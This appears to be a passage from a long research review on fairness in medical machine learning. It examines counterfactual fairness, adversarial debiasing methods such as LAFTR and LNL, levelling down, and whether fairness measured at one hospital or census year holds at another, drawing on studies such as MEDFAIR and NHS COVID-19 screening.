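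(1/n) Σ [ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · difference(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ′)) ]

This penalty depends on accurate counterfactuals. Suppose a network infers a "true severity" of 60 for the patient above because some of the recording bias has leaked into its estimate of U. When the network changes her group, it will compute the wrong counterfactual score, and the penalty will push the model towards the wrong correction.

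*Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2020) reduces this leakage by using adversarial training to remove information about A from the inferred background variables. A second stage of training then applies the penalty. On the Adult income data, accuracy fell from 84.22% to 83.74%, while the average difference between a person's prediction and their counterfactual prediction (measured on squared log-odds) fell from 0.0114 to 0.0002.

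Grari and colleagues calculated those differences with their own inferred counterfactuals, which favours their method. A more convincing test used 5,000 simulated insurance customers whose true counterfactuals they knew. The true difference fell from 0.1838 to 0.0014, but accuracy fell from 99.49% to 93.19%. A method that replaced the adversary with maximum mean discrepancy kept accuracy at 99.29% but left a true difference of 0.1557, so its inferred counterfactuals were evidently inaccurate. All the tests on real data used random splits of one dataset.

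### The recording method changes

Suppose now that a second hospital adopts the severity predictor X − 10A. Its recording method adds only 4 points for group 1, so X = U + 4A, and the predictor gives

X − 10A = U + 4A − 10A = U − 6A

For a patient whose true severity is 50, the results are:

| Hospital | Group | Recorded score | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 60 | 50 |
| First | 0 | 50 | 50 |
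| Second | 1 | 54 | 44 |
| Second | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The corrected predictor was exactly fair at the first hospital but is unfair by 6 points at the second, where the uncorrected score is unfair by only 4. In general, if the new hospital adds c points, the corrected predictor is unfair by |c − 10| and the uncorrected score by |c|, so the correction helps only if c is greater than 5.

If the second hospital instead had more patients from group 1, or sicker patients, but recorded scores the same way as the first, X − 10A would still equal U for every patient. Counterfactual fairness can therefore survive a change in who the patients are if the equations linking A to the features stay the same. Demographic parity might not, because the share of each group flagged depends on how sick that group is.

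The second hospital can't reliably estimate its own correction from the difference between the groups' average scores alone, because that difference may reflect real illness as well as recording bias. If the groups were equally ill, the difference would be 4 points, which is the right correction. If patients in group 1 were 3 points sicker on average, the difference would be 7 points, and subtracting it would make the predictor unfair by 3 points in the opposite direction from the recording bias.

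### When the fair predictor is also the most accurate

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, give a more formal reason to expect transfer. They argue that fairness may appear to reduce accuracy because accuracy is measured on biased data. The link between group and label in the training data may be a shortcut that is absent from the population where the model will be used.

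They assume that the link is "purely spurious": once the group is known, only the features that A does not affect carry information about the label. Call those features V. They also assume that no causal effects happen to cancel out exactly. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only V, and which group measure it satisfies depends on how the bias arose:

| Source of bias | Example | Equivalent group measure | Most accurate in an unbiased population? |
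| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement error: A affects the recorded label but not the true one | Police are likelier to report crimes by one group | Demographic parity | No guarantee |
| Selection on the label: Y and A affect who enters the data | Sick people and richer people are likelier to have lab tests | Equalized odds | Yes, if the label is equally common in both populations |
| Selection on predictors: X and A affect who enters the data | A bank has records only for its own customers | Calibration | Yes |

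The matches follow from how V and A are related in each setting. With measurement error, V is independent of A, so a predictor that uses V flags each group at the same rate. When Y and A determine who enters the data, V and A become related, but only through Y. V is still independent of A among sick people and among healthy people, which gives equalized odds. When the predictors and A determine who enters, A is related to Y only through V, so people with the same value of V have the same chance of illness whatever their group, which gives calibration.

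The accuracy result needs one more step. In an unbiased population, the best possible prediction is P(Y | V), because A adds nothing. Choosing people by their predictors does not alter P(Y | V), so a model can learn it from the biased data. Choosing people by their label can alter it. But by Bayes' theorem,

P(Y | V) = P(V | Y) P(Y) / P(V)

and this kind of selection leaves P(V | Y) unchanged, so P(Y | V) also stays the same if P(Y) does. With measurement error, the model never sees the true labels, and no such guarantee follows.

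Anthis and Veitch tested this on the Adult data by assigning people at random to an artificial group, letting group membership alter the recorded race, and adding each kind of bias. Their fair predictor averages an ordinary model's predictions with the group variable A set to 0 and to 1, weighted by each group's share of the target population. With selection on the label, it was less accurate than the ordinary model on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (86.6% against 85.7%), where it matched a model trained on unbiased data. With measurement error, it was again less accurate on the biased data and more accurate on the unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%), but a model trained on unbiased data reached 86.7%. With selection on predictors, all the models were almost equally accurate on the unbiased data. These results confirm the theory in a setting built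 to satisfy its assumptions.

Researchers dispute how closely counterfactual fairness matches group measures such as demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. Anthis and Veitch's experiment suggests that the answer depends on how the data arose. Their fair predictor satisfied demographic parity almost exactly under measurement error, but the groups' flag rates differed by 13 or 14 percentage points under the two kinds of selection. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proved that, under one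 particular causal model, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people who share the same value of a hidden variable.

### A new site with its own biases

Anthis and Veitch's accuracy result is about moving from a biased population to an unbiased one. A second hospital is usually another biased population, with its own referral habits and ways of recording illness.

Suppose, in another invented example, that a test is positive for 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in both groups. In an unbiased population where 20% of each group is sick, a positive result means a 50% chance of illness, and a counterfactually fair model learns to predict 50%. But a second hospital admits sicker patients from group 1, so 50% of its group-1 patients are sick, compared with 20% of its group-0 patients. A positive result there means an 80% chance of illness in group 1 and 50% in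 group 0. The model still predicts 50% for every positive result, so it understates the risk for group 1, and a model that used A would be more accurate. Flagging everyone with a positive test still satisfies equalized odds, so the model remains fair in that sense, but it is no longer the most accurate predictor.

The assumption of a purely spurious link, like the premise of LNL, fails when age or sex affects the disease itself. Fluid around the lungs is a recurring example in this research. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), which generates counterfactual versions of the Boston X-rays, assumes that age is a cause of this fluid. If so, a predictor that is counterfactually fair with respect to age has to ignore part of a patient's real risk. Anthis and Veitch leave such cases to future work.

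### A wrong causal graph

Data cannot determine which causal model is right. Kusner and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and that even experiments on every variable generally could not rule out the wrong ones.

Patients in group 1 might have severity scores 10 points higher because of the recording method, or because they are 10 points sicker on average. The recorded scores could look identical in either case. If the groups do differ in illness, X − 10A removes real severity, and a group 1 patient whose true severity is 60 appears to be at 50. If the developer had attributed the difference to recording, the predictor would still pass every test of counterfactual fairness, because those tests would use the same wrong causal model.

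Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, measured the effect of a mistake in the causal graph, using images of coloured digits for which they had chosen the true causal relationships. They compared three ways of generating counterfactual images. A deterministic generator changes the chosen variable and holds the others fixed. An undirected generator also changes any variable correlated with the chosen one. A causal generator changes the chosen variable and only those others that it affects according to the graph. With the right graph, the causal generator was the best or close to the best in every test. When they reversed every arrow in the graph, it did about as badly as the worse of the other two each time. Real mistakes will often be less extreme.

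The meaning of the counterfactual is also unclear. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant, and ask which white Bob he should be compared with. The white Bob might have been raised by white parents in the same neighbourhood or a different one, and he might have had a different education. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that the definition has no content until a developer chooses which possible worlds count. That choice may be harder to defend at another hospital, where race and income may be related differently.

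### Training across changing domains

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Counterfactual Fairness-aware Domain Generalization in Changing Environments*, designed a method for data that change gradually over a sequence of domains. Their model, DCFDG, infers four background variables, two for the features that A affects and two for the remaining features. In each pair, one variable is stable, holding information that should mean the same thing in every domain, and the other holds information specific to each domain. The classifier uses A and the two stable variables. Training penalises the classifier if its prediction changes when A does, and an adversarial network helps to keep information about A out of the stable variable for the features that A affects.

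Lin and colleagues trained on the first half of each sequence, used the next sixth for tuning and tested on the last third. They used three datasets:

- FairCircle is synthetic and has 12 domains, whose feature averages move along two arcs.
- The Adult data form 18 domains by age, so the model trained on younger people and predicted the incomes of older ones. The sensitive attribute was gender.
- The Chicago Crime data form 18 successive periods in 2015. The sensitive attribute was race.

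The main fairness measure was the total causal effect, the change in the probability of a given prediction if everyone's sensitive attribute were switched. The table compares DCFDG with the most accurate of seven rival methods on each dataset.

| Dataset | DCFDG accuracy (%) | DCFDG causal effect (points) | Best rival's accuracy (%) | That rival's causal effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
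| FairCircle | 88.70 | 1.2 | 89.25 | 50.3 |
| Adult | 69.85 | 2.2 | 68.04 | 8.1 |
| Chicago Crime | 55.93 | 0.1 | 56.19 | 16.8 |

DCFDG was much fairer at about the same accuracy. Removing its fairness penalty raised its causal effect on the Adult data from 2.2 to 27.6 points but raised accuracy only from 69.85% to 72.24%, so the penalty improved fairness in domains that the model had not seen.

A low causal effect is less impressive when the model predicts poorly. Two of the rival methods had effects of only 1.8 and 3.4 points on FairCircle, but their accuracy was 49.99%, no better than chance. DCFDG's accuracy of 56% on the crime data is not much better. The total causal effect is also an average, and Kusner and colleagues had warned that an average of zero can hide a model that favours half the people and harms the other half. Lin and colleagues partly address this by also measuring the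 effect within subgroups, where it was at most 2.6 points on the Adult data. On real data, any such measure also depends on an assumed causal model.

The domains were age bands and time periods, not institutions. DCFDG also assumes that the stable information has the same distribution everywhere. Its encoder for that information is fixed after training, so it could fail in the same way as X − 10A if a new site recorded the features differently.

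### Tests at a second hospital

Researchers very rarely test counterfactual methods on real data from a second institution. No published study appears to have trained a counterfactually fair classifier at one hospital and checked whether it remained so at another. Even *Calibrated Counterfactual Conformal Fairness* (2025), which proposes a method for shifting data, lists only four standard datasets in its evaluation plan: Adult, COMPAS, Law School and German Credit.

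The closest test is another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which used the Stanford and Boston chest X-rays. They selected Stanford images so that fluid around the lungs was strongly but misleadingly linked to sex. They then generated one synthetic image for each real one, with the link reversed, and trained a classifier on both. Some synthetic images were counterfactual versions of real X-rays, and others were new. The causal generator relied on the assumptions that age affects fluid and that both affect lung volume. Only 10% of the training data had labels.

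On the Boston images, they measured the gap in AUROC between the best- and worst-served groups:

| Training images | AUROC | Gap by sex | Gap by age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real only | 0.8729 | 0.0214 | 0.0867 |
| Plus counterfactuals, deterministic | 0.8905 | 0.0196 | 0.0622 |
| Plus counterfactuals, undirected | 0.8942 | 0.0202 | 0.0774 |
| Plus counterfactuals, causal | 0.8967 | 0.0194 | 0.0667 |
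| Plus new images, deterministic | 0.8918 | 0.0192 | 0.0552 |
| Plus new images, undirected | 0.8899 | 0.0187 | 0.0697 |
| Plus new images, causal | 0.8922 | 0.0199 | 0.0519 |

Every kind of synthetic image raised accuracy and narrowed both gaps at the second hospital. The gap by sex, which the images were meant to correct, was already small and narrowed by less than 0.003. The gap by age narrowed much more, although nobody had tried to balance age. The undirected generator helped least with age because it tended to make patients look younger when removing fluid and older when adding it, which strengthened the existing link between age and disease.

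The causal graph contributed little to fairness. The deterministic generator, which ignores the graph, left a smaller age gap than the causal generator among the counterfactual images and only a slightly larger gap among the new images. Training did not penalize the classifier for changing its prediction when a patient's group changed, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether its predictions changed this way in Boston. The experiment is evidence that balancing the training data can help at a second hospital, at least when the researchers introduced the imbalance themselves.

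In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) found a larger benefit from synthetic images made without a causal graph. They trained on 201,055 Stanford X-rays and tested on 17,723 from a different US collection, ChestX-ray14. Average AUROC rose by 5.2%, and the fairness gap between the sexes narrowed by 44.6%. The result further supports adding well-chosen images, but they did not test counterfactual fairness.

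*Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) describes using counterfactual images to make models robust to new scanners. Its encoders learned to treat an X-ray and its counterfactual from another scanner as a matching pair. Encoders trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, improved the AUROC for pneumonia by 1 to 2 points in one set of tests on the Stanford images. The tests measured accuracy, not fairness gaps. There is also reason to be cautious about the images themselves, because when the generator changed a patient's sex, a classifier detected the change only 77% of the time.

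Counterfactuals may also help predict how a model's performance will change at a new site before it is used there. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained pneumonia classifiers on PadChest images from only one sex, then tested them on counterfactual and real images of the other sex. Results on the counterfactual images correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in 83% of cases. The correlation between the predicted and real changes was 0.85, compared with about 0.47 for the best of the usual tests, which alter an image's brightness, contrast or sharpness. For mammograms from new scanners, the counterfactual tests predicted the direction correctly in 96% of cases but underestimated the size of the change.

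The generator was trained on images from the scanners and sexes it simulated, but not on images from the test patients. A hospital that wanted a similar forecast would therefore need images from the new site, but not disease labels for them.

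## Do debiased models beat ordinary training at a new site?

Evidence so far suggests that debiased models usually do not beat ordinary training at a new site. In the largest comparison, which used medical images, no debiasing method reliably beat ordinary training on data from a new source, and the adversarial methods mostly did somewhat worse. A study of COVID-19 screening in England had a better result, but disease detection became much fairer only at the hospital group that supplied the training data. Experiments on US census data have had mixed results.

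### Eleven training methods on medical images

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared eleven training methods on ten public collections of medical images, including X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. One method was ordinary training, and three were adversarial (LAFTR, CFair and LNL). The others included showing the network more examples from small groups, and methods meant to keep a model accurate on new data sources. Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models. For each method, collection and sensitive attribute, they tried 20 combinations of settings, with the weight on the adversary between 0.01 and 5, and averaged the final results over three runs.

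They also compared three ways of choosing one model from the candidates:

- **Overall performance** picks the model that does best across all patients together.
- **Minimax Pareto selection** first discards any model that another model matches for every group and beats for at least one. From the rest, it picks the model with the highest AUROC for the group it serves worst.
- **Distance to optimal** starts from an imaginary model that equals the best AUROC any candidate achieved for each group, and picks the real model closest to it.

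Even among models trained without debiasing, minimax Pareto selection gave significantly better worst-group performance than selection on overall performance, with no significant loss in overall AUROC. Zong and colleagues used minimax Pareto selection for every method in the main comparison.

They then ran the chosen models unchanged on data from new sources. They tested chest X-ray models trained at Stanford on data from Boston, and the reverse. They tested Alzheimer's disease models trained on brain scans made at a magnetic field strength of 1.5 tesla on scans made at 3 tesla. Comparing groups by age, sex and race for each X-ray direction, and by age and sex for the brain scans, gives eight comparisons. The table shows each method's average rank among the eleven, where 1 is best.

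| Average rank | Ordinary training | LAFTR | CFair | LNL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall AUROC, same source | 4.63 | 5.25 | 6.22 | 7.80 |
| Overall AUROC, new source | 3.81 | 5.38 | 7.00 | 7.62 |
| Worst-group AUROC, same source | 5.12 | 4.55 | 6.60 | 7.05 |
| Worst-group AUROC, new source | 3.88 | 6.38 | 7.19 | 7.88 |
| AUROC gap, same source | 5.64 | 5.58 | 6.38 | 5.64 |
| AUROC gap, new source | 5.94 | 8.19 | 6.25 | 4.19 |

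At the training source, LAFTR ranked above ordinary training for worst-group AUROC and slightly above it for the gap. At new sources, it ranked below ordinary training on both, and its average rank for the gap was the worst of the eleven methods.

The same-source ranks cover more collections than the new-source ranks, which could explain some of that change. The X-ray results by age allow a closer comparison. When Zong and colleagues trained and tested on Boston patients, LAFTR had a slightly smaller AUROC gap than ordinary training (0.049 against 0.053). The difference was much larger at Stanford (0.050 against 0.103), but I would not rely on the Stanford figures because they vary so much between methods. When the models were trained at one hospital and tested at the other, LAFTR had the larger gap in both directions (0.071 against 0.069, and 0.104 against 0.086).

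Zong and colleagues used the Friedman test to check whether the methods' average ranks differed by more than chance would explain, then used the Nemenyi test to compare the methods in pairs. No method significantly beat ordinary training, on either the same source or a new one.

For new sources, that result is weaker than it sounds, because the Nemenyi test could not have shown any method to be significantly better than ordinary training. With eleven methods and eight comparisons, two average ranks must differ by about 5.3 to be significantly different at the 5% level. Ordinary training's average rank for overall AUROC was 3.81, so even a method that ranked first in all eight comparisons would have led it by only 2.81. The other two measures have the same problem.

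The scores themselves are more informative. The next table gives worst-group AUROC on new sources, with the gap in brackets. The X-ray figures are averages over the two directions.

| Test | Ordinary training | LAFTR | CFair | LNL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, by age | 0.777 (0.077) | 0.765 (0.088) | 0.765 (0.081) | 0.762 (0.066) |
| Chest X-rays, by race | 0.836 (0.007) | 0.838 (0.005) | 0.828 (0.006) | 0.827 (0.004) |
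| Brain scans, by age | 0.912 (0.002) | 0.808 (0.024) | 0.753 (0.093) | 0.875 (0.068) |
| Brain scans, by sex | 0.843 (0.002) | 0.776 (0.027) | 0.827 (0.019) | 0.622 (0.002) |

On the X-rays, the adversarial methods lowered AUROC for the worst-served age group by a little over 0.01. When patients were grouped by race, LAFTR did slightly better than ordinary training on both measures, though there was hardly any gap between the groups to begin with. The large losses were all on the brain scans, and the 3-tesla collection has scans from only 80 patients.

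These results are weak evidence for a general conclusion. They come from only two pairs of collections, and one pair tests a change of scanner strength, not a move to a different hospital's patients. All the networks were small (ResNet-18, which has 18 layers), partly because some collections were too small for anything larger. MEDFAIR also left out DANN, the adversarial method that had the smallest gaps at new hospitals in the 2024 study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues.

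Zong and colleagues suggest that debiasing methods fail because each targets one source of bias, while real medical data contain several at once, such as mislabelled images and groups of unequal size. One result on new sources fits this explanation. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps and does not use the sensitive attribute, had the best average rank for both overall and worst-group AUROC, but its average rank for the gap was about the same as ordinary training's.

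### When a smaller gap helps nobody

LNL had the best average rank of all eleven methods for the AUROC gap at new sources, and the second worst for worst-group AUROC. On the brain scans by sex, its gap was as small as ordinary training's, but its AUROC for the worse-served sex was 0.622 against 0.843. (The change of scanner was not to blame, because LNL already did badly on the 1.5-tesla scans.)

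A small gap like this can come from levelling down, where one group loses and nobody gains. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of sick patients in group 1 and 80% in group 2. If debiasing lowers group 1's rate to 80%, the gap disappears, but the classifier misses 100 more of every 1,000 sick patients in group 1 and detects no more in group 2. If both rates fall to 75%, the gap is still zero and both groups are worse off.

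*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) objects to levelling down, where one group loses and the worse-served group gains nothing, because it adds avoidable harm solely to achieve parity. The objection doesn't cover a loss to one group that makes a gain for the other possible, which some people would accept. Zong and colleagues think the right measure depends on the use. Equality between groups matters in intensive care because patients compete for a limited number of beds. They favour worst-group performance for diagnosis, since a correct result for one patient takes nothing from another.

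Levelling down may be common in image classifiers. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared existing fairness methods, one of them adversarial, on photographs of celebrities, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The methods generally improved the standard fairness measures, but every one lowered accuracy for both sexes.

Their explanation starts by splitting a group's expected error into three parts. N is noise in the labels, B is error that remains because the model can't fit the data, and V is error that arises because the model learned from one limited sample. For groups 0 and 1, the gap is

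|(N₀ + B₀ + V₀) − (N₁ + B₁ + V₁)|

A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so B is close to zero. If each image has a single label that everyone treats as correct, N is zero as well. That leaves |V₀ − V₁|, the difference between the groups in how well the model generalises to new images. A fairness penalty computed on the training images can't measure this difference, because the model makes almost no errors on them for either group. The penalty can still shrink the gap by making the model worse in general. For example, a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalized odds perfectly.

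The argument covers only fairness measures that a perfect classifier would satisfy, and only networks that fit their training data closely. Medical networks may fit less closely, because developers often stop training early.

Accuracy for the worse-served group can also rise while the gap between groups widens. When Zietlow and colleagues added varied synthetic faces to a training set of 10,000 images, accuracy for the worse-served sex rose from 85.68% to 85.91%, but the gap in true-positive rate widened from 23.18 to 24.65 points. The new model is therefore slightly fairer by worst-group accuracy but less fair by equal opportunity.

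Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, built a newer benchmark around this problem. It counts a method as harmless only if no group's expected error is higher than under ordinary training:

E[error of the new model | A = a] ≤ E[error of the ordinary model | A = a], for every group a

They compared thirteen methods with ordinary training on seven image collections, two of them of skin conditions, and tuned ordinary training as carefully as the other methods. Most of the methods designed for fairness did not significantly beat it. Of MEDFAIR's three adversarial methods, they included only LAFTR. On the test images, LAFTR improved results for both groups in three collections and worsened them for both in one. In the other three, it helped the better-served group and harmed the worse-served one. In four of the seven collections,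 LAFTR's results on the tuning images suggested the wrong outcome for the test images, even though both sets of images came from the same collection.

Some fairness measures can improve even when predictions get worse for the worse-served group. On HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, LAFTR raised the equalized-odds score between younger and older patients from 86.8 to 93.3 out of 100, but AUROC for the worse-served age group fell from 0.847 to 0.817.

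The most dependable method was RandAugment, which applies random distortions to the training images and was not designed for fairness. Tan and colleagues found that it improved results for both groups in all seven collections. They also found that many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, a collection in which the background is a misleading clue to the species of bird. Gains were less common when the groups were demographic. LNL's good results on coloured digits may therefore not carry over to demographic groups, since the misleading clue in the digits was also artificial.

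Large vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, did not remove the gaps either. Tan and colleagues tested several models released in 2025 or earlier, without further training. Bigger models were more accurate on average but not consistently fairer. The average accuracy gap between groups fell from 10.5 points in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 3.2 in the largest, but rose from 3.9 to 7.3 in the LLaVA-1.6 family.

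Except for Waterbirds, where the test set deliberately changes the mix of backgrounds, these comparisons used held-back images from the training collections. None of them tested a model at a new hospital, but they suggest that LAFTR often has little advantage over ordinary training even before such a move.

### COVID-19 screening at four NHS trusts

*An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023) is the most favourable hospital study of adversarial debiasing. The researchers trained a small network to identify COVID-19 in emergency patients from blood tests and vital signs while hiding the patients' ethnicity. The training records came from Oxford University Hospitals, a National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust in England. They covered 701 people with confirmed COVID-19 and controls drawn from 114,957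 people who had attended before the pandemic.

As in Zhang and colleagues' method for equalized odds, the adversary sees only the predicted probability and the true label. The classifier minimises

L_P + L_P/L_A − αL_A

where L_P is its own loss, L_A is the adversary's, and α is the weight on debiasing. The middle term is new. It is large early in training, when the adversary can still identify ethnicity easily, and is meant to push the classifier in the right direction from the start.

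Yang, Soltan and colleagues tested the model on later patients at Oxford and on patients at three other trusts, 72,223 people in all. Because there were more than two ethnic groups, they measured fairness by the standard deviations of the true-positive and false-positive rates across groups, which would both be zero under equalized odds.

| Trust | True-positive spread, ordinary | True-positive spread, adversarial | False-positive spread, ordinary | False-positive spread, adversarial |
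| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford, later patients | 0.0387 | 0.0224 | 0.0574 | 0.0539 |
| Portsmouth | 0.0490 | 0.0480 | 0.0361 | 0.0361 |
| Birmingham | 0.0985 | 0.0975 | 0.0510 | 0.0387 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.0964 | 0.0954 | 0.1039 | 0.0970 |

Debiasing reduced the true-positive spread by 42% at Oxford but by only 1% or 2% at the other trusts. In Birmingham and Bedfordshire, the ordinary model's spread was about two and a half times as large as at Oxford, so debiasing had little effect where the disparity was largest. The false-positive results are more encouraging, because the spread fell by 24% in Birmingham and 7% in Bedfordshire, though it did not change in Portsmouth. Debiasing did not increase either spread at any trust.

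The loss in accuracy was small. AUROC fell by 0.010 in Portsmouth and 0.003 in Birmingham, did not change in Bedfordshire, and rose very slightly in Oxford.

Some of the ethnic groups were tiny. The Bedfordshire data include 13 patients of mixed ethnicity, and 12.2% of all patients there had COVID-19, so perhaps one or two of those 13 did. Detecting one more would change that group's true-positive rate by 50 points or more. The spreads have no confidence intervals, and a change of 0.001 is much too small to interpret. A spread also can't show whether levelling down occurred, because it falls whether the worst-served group's rate rises or the best-served group's rate drops.

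Yang, Soltan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "demonstrably improved" equalized odds with little or no loss of performance. That is fair for true positives at Oxford and false positives in Birmingham, but generous for the other results. They acknowledge that the models did not fully satisfy equalized odds and may not suit populations unlike those of the four trusts. They also warn that a threshold chosen at one hospital may be wrong for another. They chose theirs to detect 90% of cases, but the models detected only about 84% to 87% in the tests. The share of uninfected patients correctly cleared ranged from 63% in Portsmouth, for the lower-scoring of the two models, to 82% in Bedfordshire.

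In a second experiment, the adversary was trained to predict the patient's hospital instead of their ethnicity. The true-positive spread across the four trusts fell from 0.0200 to 0.0173, and the false-positive spread from 0.0529 to 0.0480. Yang, Soltan and colleagues had pooled the patients from all four trusts and put 80% of them in the training set, so the model had trained on patients from every trust in the test. To test it at an unseen site, they would have had to leave one trust out of training.

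### Census data from other years and states

Outside medicine, census records provide the most direct tests. In *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained models on the 1994 Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and tested them on held-out Adult records and on census data from 2015. They measured unfairness by adding the gap in false-positive rates between men and women to the gap in false-negative rates.

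| Method | Equalized-odds gap, Adult test set (points) | Equalized-odds gap, 2015 data (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 15.45 | 14.65 |
| LAFTR | 11.96 | 14.80 |
| Adversary that sees only predictions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.92 | 12.35 |

LAFTR lost all of its advantage over ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues' method kept about a quarter of its advantage, 2.3 points out of 9.5. Wang and colleagues were introducing a rival method, which gave them some incentive to show that the older ones were fragile, but the drop is large.

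*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the newer census data, says the two sets of records come from different government surveys as well as different years. The $50,000 threshold also marked a relatively higher income in 1994, when about 24% of people earned more than that, compared with about 37% of people in the 2018 income data. The models therefore faced several shifts at once, including a big change in how common the high-income label was.

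Adversarial debiasing did much better under an artificial shift. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, altered the test distribution of the Adult data and compared an adversarial model with a plain network. The adversarial model had a demographic-parity gap of 0.83 points and an accuracy of 78.80%, against 15.11 points and 82.09% for the plain network. On a newer income task the gap was 1.96 points against 3.51, and on an employment task there was practically no difference (1.09 against 1.10). The benefit of adversarial debiasing can therefore persist under some shifts. However, the Adult result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that labelled everyone a low earner would have no gap and, on the original data, would be right about three-quarters of the time.

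Ding and colleagues released income data for every US state for each year from 2014 to 2018. In one experiment, they trained a standard model (gradient-boosted decision trees) in one state and tested it in the other 49. They ran the experiment with and without a correction that sets a different threshold for each racial group to achieve demographic parity in the training state. Both accuracy and the parity gap could go up or down in a new state, and a model that met demographic parity in the training state could violate it elsewhere. The study did not test adversarial methods.

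Time mattered less over the shorter period from 2014 to 2018. Models trained on national data from 2014 were slightly less accurate on 2018 data, but their parity gaps hardly changed, with or without a fairness method. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who used a different fairness measure and data about two decades apart.

Fitting a separate model for each state, with its own thresholds, was somewhat more accurate across the country than using one national correction (80.2% versus 79.2%), and both came within a percentage point of parity between Black and white people. But choosing thresholds for each state requires labelled data from that state, including people's race, and a hospital adopting a model from elsewhere may not have equivalent data for its own patients.

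## Does fairness at the training hospital predict fairness elsewhere?

A developer who has trained several models on one hospital's data will naturally choose the one with the smallest fairness gap there. This helps patients elsewhere only if models that are fairer at the first hospital also tend to be fairer at others. Yang and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays in their 2024 study of medical imaging. Accuracy at the Boston training hospital predicted accuracy on outside images well. Fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere reasonably well for only about half of the combinations of disease and patient group, and for some, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

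### One training hospital, five outside collections

Yang and colleagues trained their models on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, for four labels: No Finding, effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly. The sensitive attribute was age, race, sex, or sex and race together. For each of these 16 combinations they used six training methods:

- ordinary training
- ReSample, which evens out how often training shows each group
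- GroupDRO, which gives most weight to the group with the highest loss
- DANN, whose adversary tries to predict the group from the representation
- CDANN, whose adversaries also take the label into account
- MA, which keeps a moving average of the network's weights

Twelve settings for each method and three random seeds brought the total to 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 models, all DenseNet-121 networks. The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in false-negative rate, or in false-positive rate for No Finding. The pairs were patients aged 80–100 and 18–40, white and Black patients, men and women, and white men and Black women.

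Five collections supplied the outside images:

| Collection | Source | Images | Aged 18–40 (%) | Aged 80–100 (%) | Labels × attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert | Stanford, US | 222,792 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Bethesda, US | 112,120 | 27.7 | 0.9 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| SIIM | Bethesda, US | 11,582 | 27.3 | 0.9 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 9.2 | 22.6 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
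| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 16.0 | 5.1 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

The last column adds up to 42 settings. CheXpert is the only outside collection that records race, so only eight of the 42 involve race. The other 34 involve only age or sex.

### Models that encode more have larger gaps

Yang and colleagues trained a probe to predict the sensitive attribute from each model's representation, then compared the probe's AUROC with the model's fairness gap in Boston. The two were positively correlated, with coefficients of 0.82 for No Finding by age, 0.81 for cardiomegaly by age, 0.71 for effusion by race and 0.59 for pneumothorax by sex.

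Yang and colleagues read this as evidence that models use demographic features as shortcuts, though they acknowledge that a model can encode an attribute without using it. The correlation could also arise because some of the models compared were trained to reduce both encoding and unfairness. A stronger penalty could then lower both without one causing the other.

Some encoding is also unavoidable when disease rates differ between groups. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, lists the rates for each group. In Boston, the label No Finding applied to 64.0% of images from patients aged 18–40 and 23.3% of images from patients aged 80–100. If a representation contained only the correct label, a probe that guessed "young" for every image with No Finding would be right about 64.0% of the young and 76.7% of the old,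 for an AUROC of (0.640 + 0.767) / 2, or about 0.70. Even a perfect classifier would therefore reveal a good deal about age. For pneumothorax and sex, where the rates are 2.8% for women and 4.0% for men, the same calculation gives 0.506, barely above guessing.

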